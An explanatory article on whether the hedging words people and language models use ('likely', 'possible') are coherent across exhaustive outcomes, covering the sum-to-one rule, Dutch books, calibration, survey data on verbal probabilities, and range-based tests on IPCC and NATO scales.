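# Do a language model's hedging words add up? Verbal probabilities across exhaustive outcomes

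## Hedging words, exhaustive outcomes and the sum-to-one rule

A hedging word is a word or phrase, such as "likely", "possible", "could" or "almost certain", that marks how sure a speaker is. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn to write from human text and use these words too. Some research on models uses the term more narrowly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language as words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly", which would leave out "almost certain". A single hedging word is hard to check, because an event correctly called "likely" can still fail to happen. Several hedging words can be checked against each other if they describe every item on a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The probabilities of those outcomes must add up to one, so if the words stand for probabilities at all, the word chosen for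 one outcome limits which words fit the others.

Suppose a user asks a model why a gas boiler keeps shutting down. An engineer has narrowed the fault to one of three causes: the pressure sensor, a blocked drain pipe or the fan. The model replies that the sensor is the likely cause, that a blocked pipe is quite possible, and that it could well be the fan. Each phrase sounds reasonable by itself, but the probabilities the three phrases suggest may not add up to one.

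Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people to put percentages on phrases like these. According to *Words of estimative probability*, which summarises their survey, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility". If "real possibility" stands in for the two weaker phrases about the boiler, the model's answer adds up to anything between 0.95 and 2.5. Few readers would choose the same end of the range for all three phrases, so the spread is narrower in practice, but small differences matter too. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on "possible" and got about 51 out of 100 on average, against about 37 in a benchmark drawn from studies of people. When two of three outcomes are described with a word like that, the difference changes the total by 28 points.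 The boiler answer fits 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1, about as well as it fits 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to an impossible 1.7.

The engineer's narrowing of the fault matters because the test needs an exhaustive set of outcomes, which here means a list of which exactly one must happen. If the sensor and the fan could both be broken, 0.6 for each might be a good judgment. If a fourth cause is possible, three good probabilities might total only 0.8. Without this condition, a total other than one may only mean that the speaker had a different list in mind, so experimenters state the condition in the question. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, asked family doctors to rate diagnoses "given that the patient has only one of the following illnesses". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested models on questions with three possible labels, and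 opened every question by defining the labels and stating that exactly one applies.

### The rules, and three tickets

Three rules of probability are enough to produce the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them as follows, in slightly different notation:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every A: no probability is negative.
- P(A) = 1 if A is bound to be true.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

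"The sensor, the pipe or the fan" is bound to be true, so it has probability one. The three causes exclude each other, so the addition rule, applied twice, splits that one into three parts:

P(sensor) + P(pipe) + P(fan) = 1.

With only two outcomes, an event and its negation, the same reasoning gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1, which is called complementarity. Under these rules, the probability the speaker gives to "not the sensor" must equal both 1 − P(sensor) and P(pipe) + P(fan). Li and colleagues could therefore check a model's answers against each other without knowing the correct label. They asked the model ten questions about a single item with three possible labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied, and then they asked which label was correct.

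The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey these rules is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument treats probabilities as prices, so a speaker who gives the sensor 0.5 should regard 0.5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the sensor is the cause and nothing otherwise. If the speaker gives 0.5 to each of the three causes and buys all three tickets, the total price is 1.5, but the tickets pay only 1 when exactly one cause is responsible.

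| Actual cause | Sensor ticket | Pipe ticket | Fan ticket | Buyer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pipe | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fan | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The buyer pays 1.5 and collects exactly 1, so purchases that each looked fair together lose 0.5 in every case. Prices that total less than 1 guarantee a loss for the seller instead. A speaker who sells all three tickets at 0.2 each takes in 0.6 and must pay out 1. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that if the prices obey the rules, no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

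*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turns the argument into a measurement. It treats the numbers a model writes as prices and computes the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per unit of stake, where the stake is what a ticket pays out. Against the three tickets at 0.5, the opponent sells a third of each, takes in 0.5 and pays out a third, for a certain profit of one sixth. That profit equals the gap between 0.5 and 1/3, and at least one of the three prices has to move by at least that much for the set to obey the rules.

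The argument has known weak points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a speaker who breaks the rules need never lose money, because she can refuse to bet, or meet an opponent who takes the other side of every bet and hands her a certain gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek named the second case the "Czech Book". The fault in the three prices must therefore be the mismatch itself, rather than the threat of losing money. The speaker puts a value of 1.5 on a bundle that is worth exactly 1 in every case, and the sum test needs only that mismatch. Nobody trades on the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected either, and they present their "profits" as a measure of how far the answers disagree. They add that the disagreement is in the model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything that could sensibly be called a belief. Hedging words raise a further difficulty, since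 "quite possible" is not a price, and the argument applies to such words only after somebody has attached a number or a range to them.

### Coherence and calibration

De Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when no Dutch book exists against them. Coherence, then, is the agreement of a set of probability judgments with the rules of probability, whether or not the judgments match the facts. Calibration is the agreement of stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, write the condition for a model's answers as

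P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Seven in ten of the answers given with confidence 0.7 should be correct. Checking this requires a record of what turned out to be true, while checking coherence requires only the judgments and the logic that connects them.

A speaker can be coherent and badly calibrated. For example, a speaker might diagnose a hundred boilers and each time give probabilities of 0.8 for the sensor, 0.15 for the pipe and 0.05 for the fan, which add up to one. If engineers then find 30 bad sensors, 30 blocked pipes and 40 bad fans, the cause rated at 80% occurred 30% of the time, and the cause rated at 5% occurred 40% of the time. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is coherent despite being certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%.

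A speaker can also be perfectly calibrated while breaking the sum rule on every boiler, though the example is more contrived. Suppose the boilers come in pairs. For the first boiler in each pair, she gives 0.5 to all three causes, a total of 1.5. For the second, she gives 0.5 to the true cause and 0 to the other two, a total of 0.5. Each pair then contains four judgments of 0.5, two of which come true, and two judgments of 0, which never come true.

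Her totals average one because exactly one of the three outcomes is true for every boiler, so a speaker who is calibrated across all three must give them an average probability of 1/3. Li and colleagues use this link: if a model's totals tend to be above one, or tend to be below it, across many items, the model is also miscalibrated, and the sum test can detect this without any correct answers. Errors that cancel across items, like hers, show up only when someone checks the total for each item.

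A speaker can pass both tests without saying anything useful. If she gives 1/3 to each cause every time, she is coherent. She is also calibrated over the three outcomes taken together, whatever is wrong with the boilers, because one outcome in three always comes true. But she has told the owner nothing about which part to replace. Li and colleagues note that equal probabilities would pass every other check they ran, so they also measured how often the label a model rated highest was correct. Matta and colleagues similarly point out that a predictor that always reports its own average accuracy gets a perfect calibration score but does not distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

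### A word, a stated probability, a token probability

Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty about the boiler in at least three ways. They can ask for a word and receive "likely", or ask for a number and receive "0.7", which is a stated probability. They can also read a token probability from the model's output layer. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the question is "Is the sensor the cause?", the probability of "yes" as the next token can serve as a measure of confidence.

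Those next-token probabilities always total one, but only across the tokens that might come next in one reply. Three separate questions about the sensor, the pipe and the fan produce three separate distributions, so "yes" can get 0.5 in each. Some of the probability also goes to tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the share outside the declared answers "unexpressed mass" and lists a probability that the model prints in its reply as "a separate observable channel".

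Many papers call a stated probability "verbalized confidence", which hides the difference between words and numbers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), the verbalized score is a number between 0.0 and 1.0 that the model writes next to its answer. The "verbal confidence" of Matta and colleagues is also a number, so neither measures hedging words. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers need an extra step to convert a phrase like "I am not very sure" into a number, and the result then depends partly on the conversion they choose.

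A finding about one of the three measures may not hold for the others, even within one model. Li and colleagues gave the model Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of statements, each a claim and its negation. The probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, but the model's token probabilities totalled about 0.74 on average and its stated probabilities about 1.05. Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang kept the models' answers constant and changed only the preceding text, the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models report with confidence computed from their output layer, and finds that models tuned to follow instructions often report more confidence while the gap between the two measures widens.

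There is less evidence comparing words directly with numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it answered with a number. The number was a rating on which 5 meant certain, not a probability, and the experiment examined overconfidence rather than whether probabilities add up to one. Still, the result shows that the form of the answer can change how sure a model appears.

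Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argues that asking people for a number prompts them to apply the rules of probability. Someone who has just given one candidate a 30% chance of winning can see that 70% is left for the other. Verbal scales have no such hard limit, so a person can call one of two candidates "extremely likely" to win and the other "fairly likely" without noticing anything wrong. In his experiment, students' numbers for two exhaustive outcomes summed to about 100%, while their verbal ratings of both outcomes rose together when the evidence for both was strong. Windschitl also doubted that a set of verbal answers has a total in any clear sense.

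Witteman and colleagues found no such split among their 86 doctors, whose assessments were much the same on verbal, numerical and mixed scales. But those doctors marked a point on a continuous line with verbal labels beside it, and the researchers measured the mark with a ruler. This is closer to giving a number than to choosing a word, so the result does not rule out Windschitl's explanation for people. It is still unknown whether that explanation applies to a model, which has read many percentages that add up to 100, and results on stated probabilities cannot settle this.

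### Above one and below one

A set of judgments can fail the sum test by totaling more than one or less than one, and the technical names for these failures are confusing. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, described people's judgments as "complementary in the binary case and subadditive in the general case". By "subadditive" they meant that the parts add up to more than the whole. The term comes from mathematics, where a function is subadditive if its value for the whole is no greater than the sum of its values for the parts. "Sub" therefore describes the whole, but most readers take it to describe the sum of the parts. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, followed the mathematical usage and called totals below one superadditive.

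Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, objected that "subadditive" and "superadditive" seem to mean the opposite of what they should, and swapped them. Later papers use both conventions. When the parts add up to more than the whole, *Dissecting Bayes* calls the estimates super-additive, while *Deep distortions in faces and places* calls them subadditive.

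The same conflict appears in work on language models. Li and colleagues use "subadditivity" for three probabilities that total 1.14. Petridis and colleagues use it for pairs of opposite words whose numbers total less than 100, such as "likely" and "unlikely", which total 85 in their human benchmark. They then liken this shortfall to the finding that splitting an event into its parts raises people's total estimate, which is the opposite effect. "Sum above one" and "sum below one" are longer terms, but they are clear without a definition.

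## How a hedging word is given a numerical meaning

For decades, psychologists have asked people which numbers they attach to hedging words, and researchers now ask language models the same questions. The answers depend on both the word and the form of reply that the question allows.

### One number per word

The simplest method is to show people a sentence containing a hedging word and ask for a percentage. *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) credits the CIA analyst Sherman Kent with a well-known exercise of this kind, involving about two dozen NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. In 1951 an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", which Kent took to mean a chance of about 65%. Collins recounts in *How likely is “likely”?* that when Kent asked members of the Board of National Estimates what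 they thought the phrase meant, they gave figures from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed a scale for the CIA. It put "almost certain" at 93%, with a range from 87% to 99%, according to the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*.

Group averages vary less than individual answers. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the instructions and contexts differed. Individual answers varied considerably in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz), where 115 psychology students gave estimates for "likely" that ranged from 50% to 95%.

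Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for modified words: a modifier halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" is 70, "very likely" is halfway from there to 100, at 85. For negations, the version of the rule that fits their averages starts from the opposite end. "Likely" is 30 short of 100, so "unlikely" is 15 above 0. The pair then totals 85, the same total that Petridis and colleagues report for people. In general, a word worth x and its negation total

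x + (100 − x)/2 = 50 + x/2,

which is below 100 unless x is 100. A speaker who says that rain is likely and that a dry day is unlikely has said nothing odd, yet the averages put the two statements 15 points short of a full scale.

"Possible" was the exception among the 52 expressions because it had what Mosteller and Youtz called "distinctly different meanings for different people". Petridis and colleagues describe two peaks in people's answers, one near zero and one near fifty. The first group may take the word to mean "it cannot be ruled out", and the second "it could go either way". The average of about 37 falls between the peaks. For example, if 29% of people answered 5 and 71% answered 50, the average would be about 37 even though nobody gave that answer. A sum that uses 0.37 for "possible" may therefore rely on a value that very few readers have in mind.

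A more recent synthesis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), shows a different weakness of averages. It combined 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people and a median of 70, and kept the 35 expressions that at least four investigations had covered. "Likely" appeared in 18 investigations and "possible" in 22. The pooled means ran from 7.24% for "impossible" to 94.79% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50.05%. The mean for "impossible" is above zero because nobody can answer below zero, so any stray answer pulls it up. Under these norms, an answer that called one cause definite and the other two impossible would total about 109% and fail the sum test, even though it is coherent. Vogel and colleagues also found significant differences between studies for 29 of the 35 expressions. Students made up most of the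 samples, and only one study asked patients.

People often round the numbers they assign to hedging words. In a quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than half of the estimates were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. One participant in five rounded every answer. Rounding may therefore explain why some totals are slightly above or below 100.

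The number people attach to a hedging word also depends on the event it describes. The US National Weather Service allows its forecasters to use "chance" for rain only when the probability is 30%, 40% or 50%, so forecasters know the word as a technical term. When researchers asked forecasters about other subjects, they took "chance" to mean 39% on average for an ankle injury being a sprain rather than a break, and 18% for life-threatening effects from a flu shot. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) reviews this experiment and concludes that "meanings cannot be legislated". This is a particular problem for the sum test because the outcomes in one set usually differ in how common they are. If two causes of a boiler fault are both described as "possible", a reader can still attach a higher number to the more familiar one.

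### A lower and an upper bound

Asking a person for one number hides how vague a hedging word is to them. Researchers can instead ask for the lowest and highest probability the word could stand for. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues asked for both as a first step in the experiments reported in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986). The median width of a person's range was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", more than 0.5 for "possible", and in between for "likely". In a 1991 study by Robert Hamm, 65 people gave bounds for 19 terms, and the median width was zero only for "absolutely impossible", "toss-up" and "absolutely certain".

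Someone who would accept any figure from 5% to 55% for "possible" has to pick one when a survey requires a single number. Two people with the same range could pick opposite ends of it, so the two peaks of "possible" may partly reflect shared vagueness. Single-number surveys cannot distinguish this from real disagreement about the word's meaning.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues asked 809 people for a lowest, a best and a highest value for each of seven phrases from the US intelligence community's reporting standard. People do not always find this easy. The researchers had to rearrange some answers because the three values were in the wrong order. Budescu and Wallsten found that few people gave a range in studies that allowed but did not require one.

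A pair of bounds also gives a word sharp cutoffs that its meaning lacks. If a person says that "likely" runs from 0.6 to 0.9, it would be odd to conclude that 0.59 doesn't fit at all and that 0.61 fits as well as 0.75. How wide a person sets the bounds will depend on how good a fit they require, which the question doesn't specify.

### How well each probability fits

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues represent a word's meaning with a membership function, which assigns every probability p a value μ(p) between 0 and 1 according to how well p fits the word. A value of 0 means that p does not fit at all, 1 means that p is a perfect example, and a value in between, such as 0.5, means that p fits to some degree. The function describes one person's understanding of the word in one context.

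To measure how well a word fits different probabilities, the researchers showed people two spinners, each with a marked area representing a different probability. People indicated which spinner the word described better, and how much better. From many such comparisons, the researchers worked out a curve for each person and word. People gave similar answers when they repeated the task, and a later study found that asking for ratings of fit produced much the same curves with less effort.

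A curve of this kind yields both a point reading and a range reading. One candidate for the point is the peak, the probability with the highest membership. Another is the average of all probabilities weighted by membership:

W = ∫ p μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp.

To get a range, one chooses a threshold and keeps every probability whose membership value is at least that high. The table shows this for two invented triangular curves. The curve for "likely" rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at 0.7 and falls back to 0 at 1. The curve for "possible" rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at 0.3 and falls back to 0 at 0.9.

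| Reading | "Likely" | "Possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Range with membership of at least 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Range with membership above 0 | 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 0.90 |

An answer that uses "likely" once and "possible" twice totals 1.3 if one adds the peaks and 1.53 if one adds the weighted averages, even though both totals come from the same person's understanding of the words. Budescu and Wallsten call it an open empirical question which point measure, if any, is best.

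Real curves vary more than these triangles. Most have a single, often lopsided peak, but a sizeable minority rise or fall across the whole scale. Only a few words, such as "toss-up", have narrow curves. People's curves for the same phrase also differ in both shape and position. For "very good chance", 44% of the curves had a single peak and 44% kept rising towards certainty. For people with rising curves, a higher probability always makes the phrase fit better, so any upper bound below 1 would be wrong.

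The curves have some predictive value. In one experiment, people bid for lotteries whose odds a forecaster had described in words. In about half of the cases, the forecaster's phrase ranked higher on the bidder's curves than any other phrase the forecaster had used for that probability. Budescu and Wallsten thought this remarkable given how many phrases the forecasters used. In the other half, the bidder would have expected a different phrase or found another just as good.

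### Phrases as distributions

Membership values need not add up to one across the scale, so the curve is not a probability distribution. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Peiqi Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) proposes using distributions instead. Earlier work on calibration gave each phrase a single score, but this paper gives "likely" or "maybe" a spread of probabilities, each with its own weight. It extends the usual measures of calibration to phrases in this form, adds a method for correcting a speaker's choice of phrases afterwards, and applies both to radiologists and language models.

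In the sum test, using a distribution of readings for each word instead of its average does not change the expected total. The expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the readings vary together. If "likely" averages 0.73 and "possible" averages 0.4, one "likely" and two uses of "possible" have an expected total of 1.53. Distributions also help estimate how far the total may stray from 1.53. That depends on whether the readings vary together, as they would if a reader who takes one "possible" as a low number takes the other as low too.

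Wang and colleagues place their distributions on the simplex, the set of lists of probabilities that add up to one. For a phrase about a single event, the list has two entries, the event and its negation, so complementarity holds automatically within the phrase. But a model that applies three phrases to three outcomes produces three separate distributions, and nothing in this construction ensures that the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to one.

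Budescu and Wallsten had objected to this kind of representation thirty years earlier. A distribution over probabilities assigns an exact weight to 0.6 and another to 0.7, but someone who says "likely" because she can't be more precise has no such weights in mind. The objection is strong when the distribution represents one person's vagueness, but weaker when it describes a population of readers, because a survey can count how many of them chose each number.

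### How models read the words

A researcher can put the single-number question to a model almost unchanged. The model replies with a probability that describes what somebody's word means, which need not be the model's own confidence in an answer. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tried to keep the two apart by writing sentences in which a named person believes that something is, for example, "somewhat likely", and asking for the probability from that person's point of view. They first used 60 statements that no outsider could check, such as one about the number of pets a speaker's boss has. For each of 14 expressions, 94 people in the United States and ten models chose a number from 0 to 100.

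Eight of the ten models gave the expressions much the same probabilities as people did. GPT-4's averages differed from the group's by 4.6 points, while the typical person's differed by 8.9. Some of that difference is noise, since each person saw each expression only twice. The models' answers also varied less than the group's.

The researchers then switched to checkable statements from easy quiz questions, half of them true and half false. The speaker's hedging word stayed the same, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. But the six models that had agreed best with people gave false statements numbers that were 7 points lower on average, while people's answers shifted much less. For "possible" the models' gap was 49.5 points, because they gave a high number when they judged the statement true and a low one when they judged it false.

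The models date from 2024 and companies have since replaced them, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. If the effect persists, it undermines the method of having a model convert hedging words into numbers and then add them up. Suppose an engineer writes that a faulty sensor and a faulty fan are both possible causes of a boiler problem. A model that assigns a higher probability to the sensor might convert the first "possible" to 0.7 and the second to 0.2. The total would then partly reflect the model's own diagnosis, although the task was only to interpret the engineer's words.

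A second study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024, a preprint since published in *npj Complexity*), compares models with people over a partly different list of words. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama models and ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. The comparison group was the 123 people, mostly undergraduates, who had answered the University of Illinois survey. The researchers put 17 expressions into everyday sentences, including 15 short ones such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked for the probability of the event as a number between 0 and 1. The expressions included "likely" but not "possible".

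On the short sentences, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people for 11 expressions and GPT-4 for 12. Ballon reports 13 out of 17 in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the university's account of the published version. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". The two medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". According to Ballon, people took "likely" to mean roughly two-thirds, while GPT-4 was often closer to four-fifths.

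The largest difference between a model and people in Tang and colleagues' results was for "we doubt", where ERNIE-4.0's median was 40 points from the human median. Translation may explain this, because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". Changing the prompt from English to Chinese moved GPT-4's estimate for the phrase by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65.

The question in this study was what probability "you think" the event has, given the statement. That wording invites the mixing of beliefs that Belem and colleagues found. One of the sentences is about a mountain trail with breathtaking views at dawn, and a model may give that a high probability whatever the hedging word. The high probability GPT-4 gave for "likely" could therefore come partly from what the sentences describe.

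The spreads in the two groups also measure different things. The human spread comes from disagreement among 123 people, while each model's spread comes from one system reading different sentences. When the subject of the sentence was "he" or "she", the GPT models sometimes gave a phrase the same number in every sentence, as they did for "highly likely". In those cases, treating the phrase as a single number suits a model better than it suits people.

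Tang and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, from evidence to words, by giving GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asking it to choose a phrase, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for the chance that the next measurement would fall in a certain interval. Its choices were more consistent than random ones on all four of the study's measures, but scored well below perfect on most. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on a measure of whether its wording became stronger as the evidence for an outcome did, but it did so by choosing the same phrase every time, which that measure did not penalise.

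### The speaker's table and the reader's

The result of the sum test depends on the table used to translate words into numbers, and the speaker and the reader may use different tables. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%. Suppose a model calls the sensor the likely cause, and its phrases for the other two possible causes, the pipe and the fan, are worth 0.2 and 0.15 in both tables. The total is 1 with the reader's value of 0.65 for "likely" and 1.15 with the model's value of 0.8.

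The choice of table depends on what the test is for. A test of whether a model's judgments agree with one another should use the model's own meanings. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) developed a method of this kind for people, in which each analyst selects a small vocabulary and assigns each word a numerical meaning before using it. But an owner deciding which boiler part to replace first can interpret the words only by her own meanings, and words that are coherent on the model's table can still give her probabilities for the three possible causes that don't sum to 100%.

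Publishing a shared table narrows this gap but does not close it. When Wintle and colleagues printed the official range in brackets beside each phrase, readers' own ranges overlapped with it by 66% on average, compared with 32% when readers saw the phrase alone.

Even the probabilities that a model attaches to its own hedging words are uncertain. The 17-expression comparison measured how models read "likely" in sentences that people had written, although the headline on Kejriwal's article is that chatbots "mean 80%" when they say it. A model might read "likely" as 0.8 but use it for outcomes to which it would give 0.6 if asked for a number. To learn what a model means by its own words, researchers would have to compare the words it chooses with the probabilities it gives for the same events.

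## When a set of hedging words passes the test

The sum test has two forms, one for hedging words that each stand for a single number and one for words that stand for a range. Both assume that each word has a fixed place on the probability scale, but people don't always use "likely" and "possible" that way.

### Adding single numbers

With a point reading, where each word stands for a single number, a set of words passes if the numbers sum to 100%. Suppose a model calls each of the three causes of the boiler fault "possible". The average reading of "possible" among models is about 51%, which gives a total of 153%. The average among people is about 37%, which gives 111%.

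The answer fails both times, though it is a natural way to describe three causes that nobody can yet rule out. An answer that uses the same word for every outcome passes only if the word's value is exactly 1 divided by the number of outcomes, which is 1/3 for three outcomes and 1/4 for four. A word with a fixed value can therefore pass this way for at most one length of list, and neither 0.51 nor 0.37 is exactly right for any length.

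Most individual readers would get a different total, such as 15% if they take "possible" to mean about 5%, or 150% if they take it to mean about 50%.

### Adding ranges

With a range reading, each outcome i has a lower bound l_i and an upper bound u_i. The set passes if someone could pick one probability from each range and have them total one. That is possible exactly when

Σ l_i ≤ 1 ≤ Σ u_i.

Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, credit this condition to de Campos and colleagues. For the first half of the proof, suppose that some probabilities p_i fit the ranges and total one. Then l_i ≤ p_i ≤ u_i for each outcome, and adding over all outcomes gives Σ l_i ≤ 1 ≤ Σ u_i. *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) contains the same argument.

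For the other half, suppose the condition holds. Start with each outcome's probability at its lower bound, so the total is at most one. Then gradually raise the first probability to its upper bound, then the second, and so on. The total rises continuously from Σ l_i to Σ u_i, which is at least one, so it equals one at some point, and the probabilities at that point fit. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, use an assignment of this kind in one of their proofs.

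The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a scale on which to try the test. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out these ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 0.99 to 1 |
| Very likely | 0.90 to 1 |
| Likely | 0.66 to 1 |
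| About as likely as not | 0.33 to 0.66 |
| Unlikely | 0 to 0.33 |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 0.10 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 0.01 |

The ranges are still current. Lee, Calvin and colleagues use the same ones in *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)* and add a few terms, such as "more likely than not" for probabilities above 0.5. The seventh assessment is unfinished, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of one part for August to October 2026.

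Two "likely" outcomes fail because their lower bounds total 1.32. Adding more outcomes cannot lower that total, since no probability is negative. One "likely" and two "unlikely" outcomes pass, with lower bounds that total 0.66 and upper bounds that total 1.66. Three "unlikely" outcomes fail because their upper bounds total only 0.99, but four pass because theirs total 1.32.

Three "unlikely" outcomes fail only because the upper bound is rounded to 0.33. If it were exactly one third, the set would pass, with a probability of 1/3 for each outcome. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe their category boundaries as "fuzzy", so it would be unreasonable to fault a speaker for missing by 0.01. Two "likely" outcomes miss by 0.32, which is far too much to attribute to fuzzy boundaries.

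According to the guidance note, if one outcome is "likely", all the alternatives must be "unlikely". This follows from the sum rule, because if one outcome has a probability of at least 0.66, the others share at most 0.34. The note also recommends that writers consider describing the other outcomes in the full set of alternatives, which would produce the kind of list that the sum test needs.

### Bounds that no assignment can reach

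A set can pass even when no probabilities that fit the whole set reach some of its bounds. Suppose a model calls one of two outcomes "likely" and the other "about as likely as not". The lower bounds total 0.99 and the upper bounds 1.66, so the pair passes. But the second outcome has a probability of at least 0.33, so the first can't exceed 0.67, even though the upper bound for "likely" is 1.

For a set that passes the basic test, no bound is idle exactly when every outcome i satisfies both

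l_i + Σ_{j≠i} u_j ≥ 1 and u_i + Σ_{j≠i} l_j ≤ 1,

where Σ_{j≠i} means the sum over every outcome except i. To see why, fix outcome i at its lower bound. The other outcomes must then total 1 − l_i, and by the basic test they can do so exactly when

Σ_{j≠i} l_j ≤ 1 − l_i ≤ Σ_{j≠i} u_j.

The left inequality already holds because it restates that all the lower bounds total at most one. The right inequality is the first of the two new ones. Fixing outcome i at its upper bound gives the second in the same way. Sangalli and colleagues call a set of ranges "coherent" only if it meets these stricter conditions as well as the basic one.

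Idle bounds are easy to repair. *CreINNs* (2024), which also draws on de Campos and colleagues, replaces each bound with the nearest one that some assignment can reach:

u_i* = min(u_i, 1 − Σ_{j≠i} l_j) and l_i* = max(l_i, 1 − Σ_{j≠i} u_j).

In the example, this shrinks "likely" from 0.66–1 to 0.66–0.67 and "about as likely as not" from 0.33–0.66 to 0.33–0.34. Few speakers would use two vague phrases to specify probabilities to within a hundredth, so the speaker more plausibly chose each phrase without considering the other. Such a pair passes the basic test but can fail the stricter conditions.

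Four "unlikely" outcomes also have idle lower bounds, but the effect is trivial. The probabilities of any three add up to at most 0.99, so the fourth must be at least 0.01 rather than 0.

For "likely, unlikely, unlikely", every bound can be reached, yet the words still limit each other. The upper bounds of the two "unlikely" causes add up to 0.66, but their combined probability can be at most 0.34 because the "likely" cause has a probability of at least 0.66. Destercke and colleagues give the general formula: the largest probability for a group of outcomes is either the sum of their upper bounds or one minus the sum of the other outcomes' lower bounds, whichever is smaller.

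### The same words on other scales

A set that passes on one published scale can fail on another. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* gave "likely" the range 0.66 to 0.90 and "unlikely" the range 0.10 to 0.33, so neither overlapped with the stronger terms. NATO's scale for intelligence reports, reproduced in Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), gives "likely" the range 0.60 to 0.90 and "unlikely" the range 0.10 to 0.40. The table gives the total of the lower bounds and the total of the upper bounds for five sets of words.

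| Set of words | Current IPCC scale | Older IPCC scale | NATO scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "likely" | 1.32 to 2.00, fails | 1.32 to 1.80, fails | 1.20 to 1.80, fails |
| One "likely", two "unlikely" | 0.66 to 1.66, passes | 0.86 to 1.56, passes | 0.80 to 1.70, passes |
| Three "unlikely" | 0 to 0.99, fails | 0.30 to 0.99, fails | 0.30 to 1.20, passes |
| Four "unlikely" | 0 to 1.32, passes | 0.40 to 1.32, passes | 0.40 to 1.60, passes |
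| One "likely", five "unlikely" | 0.66 to 2.65, passes | 1.16 to 2.55, fails | 1.10 to 2.90, fails |

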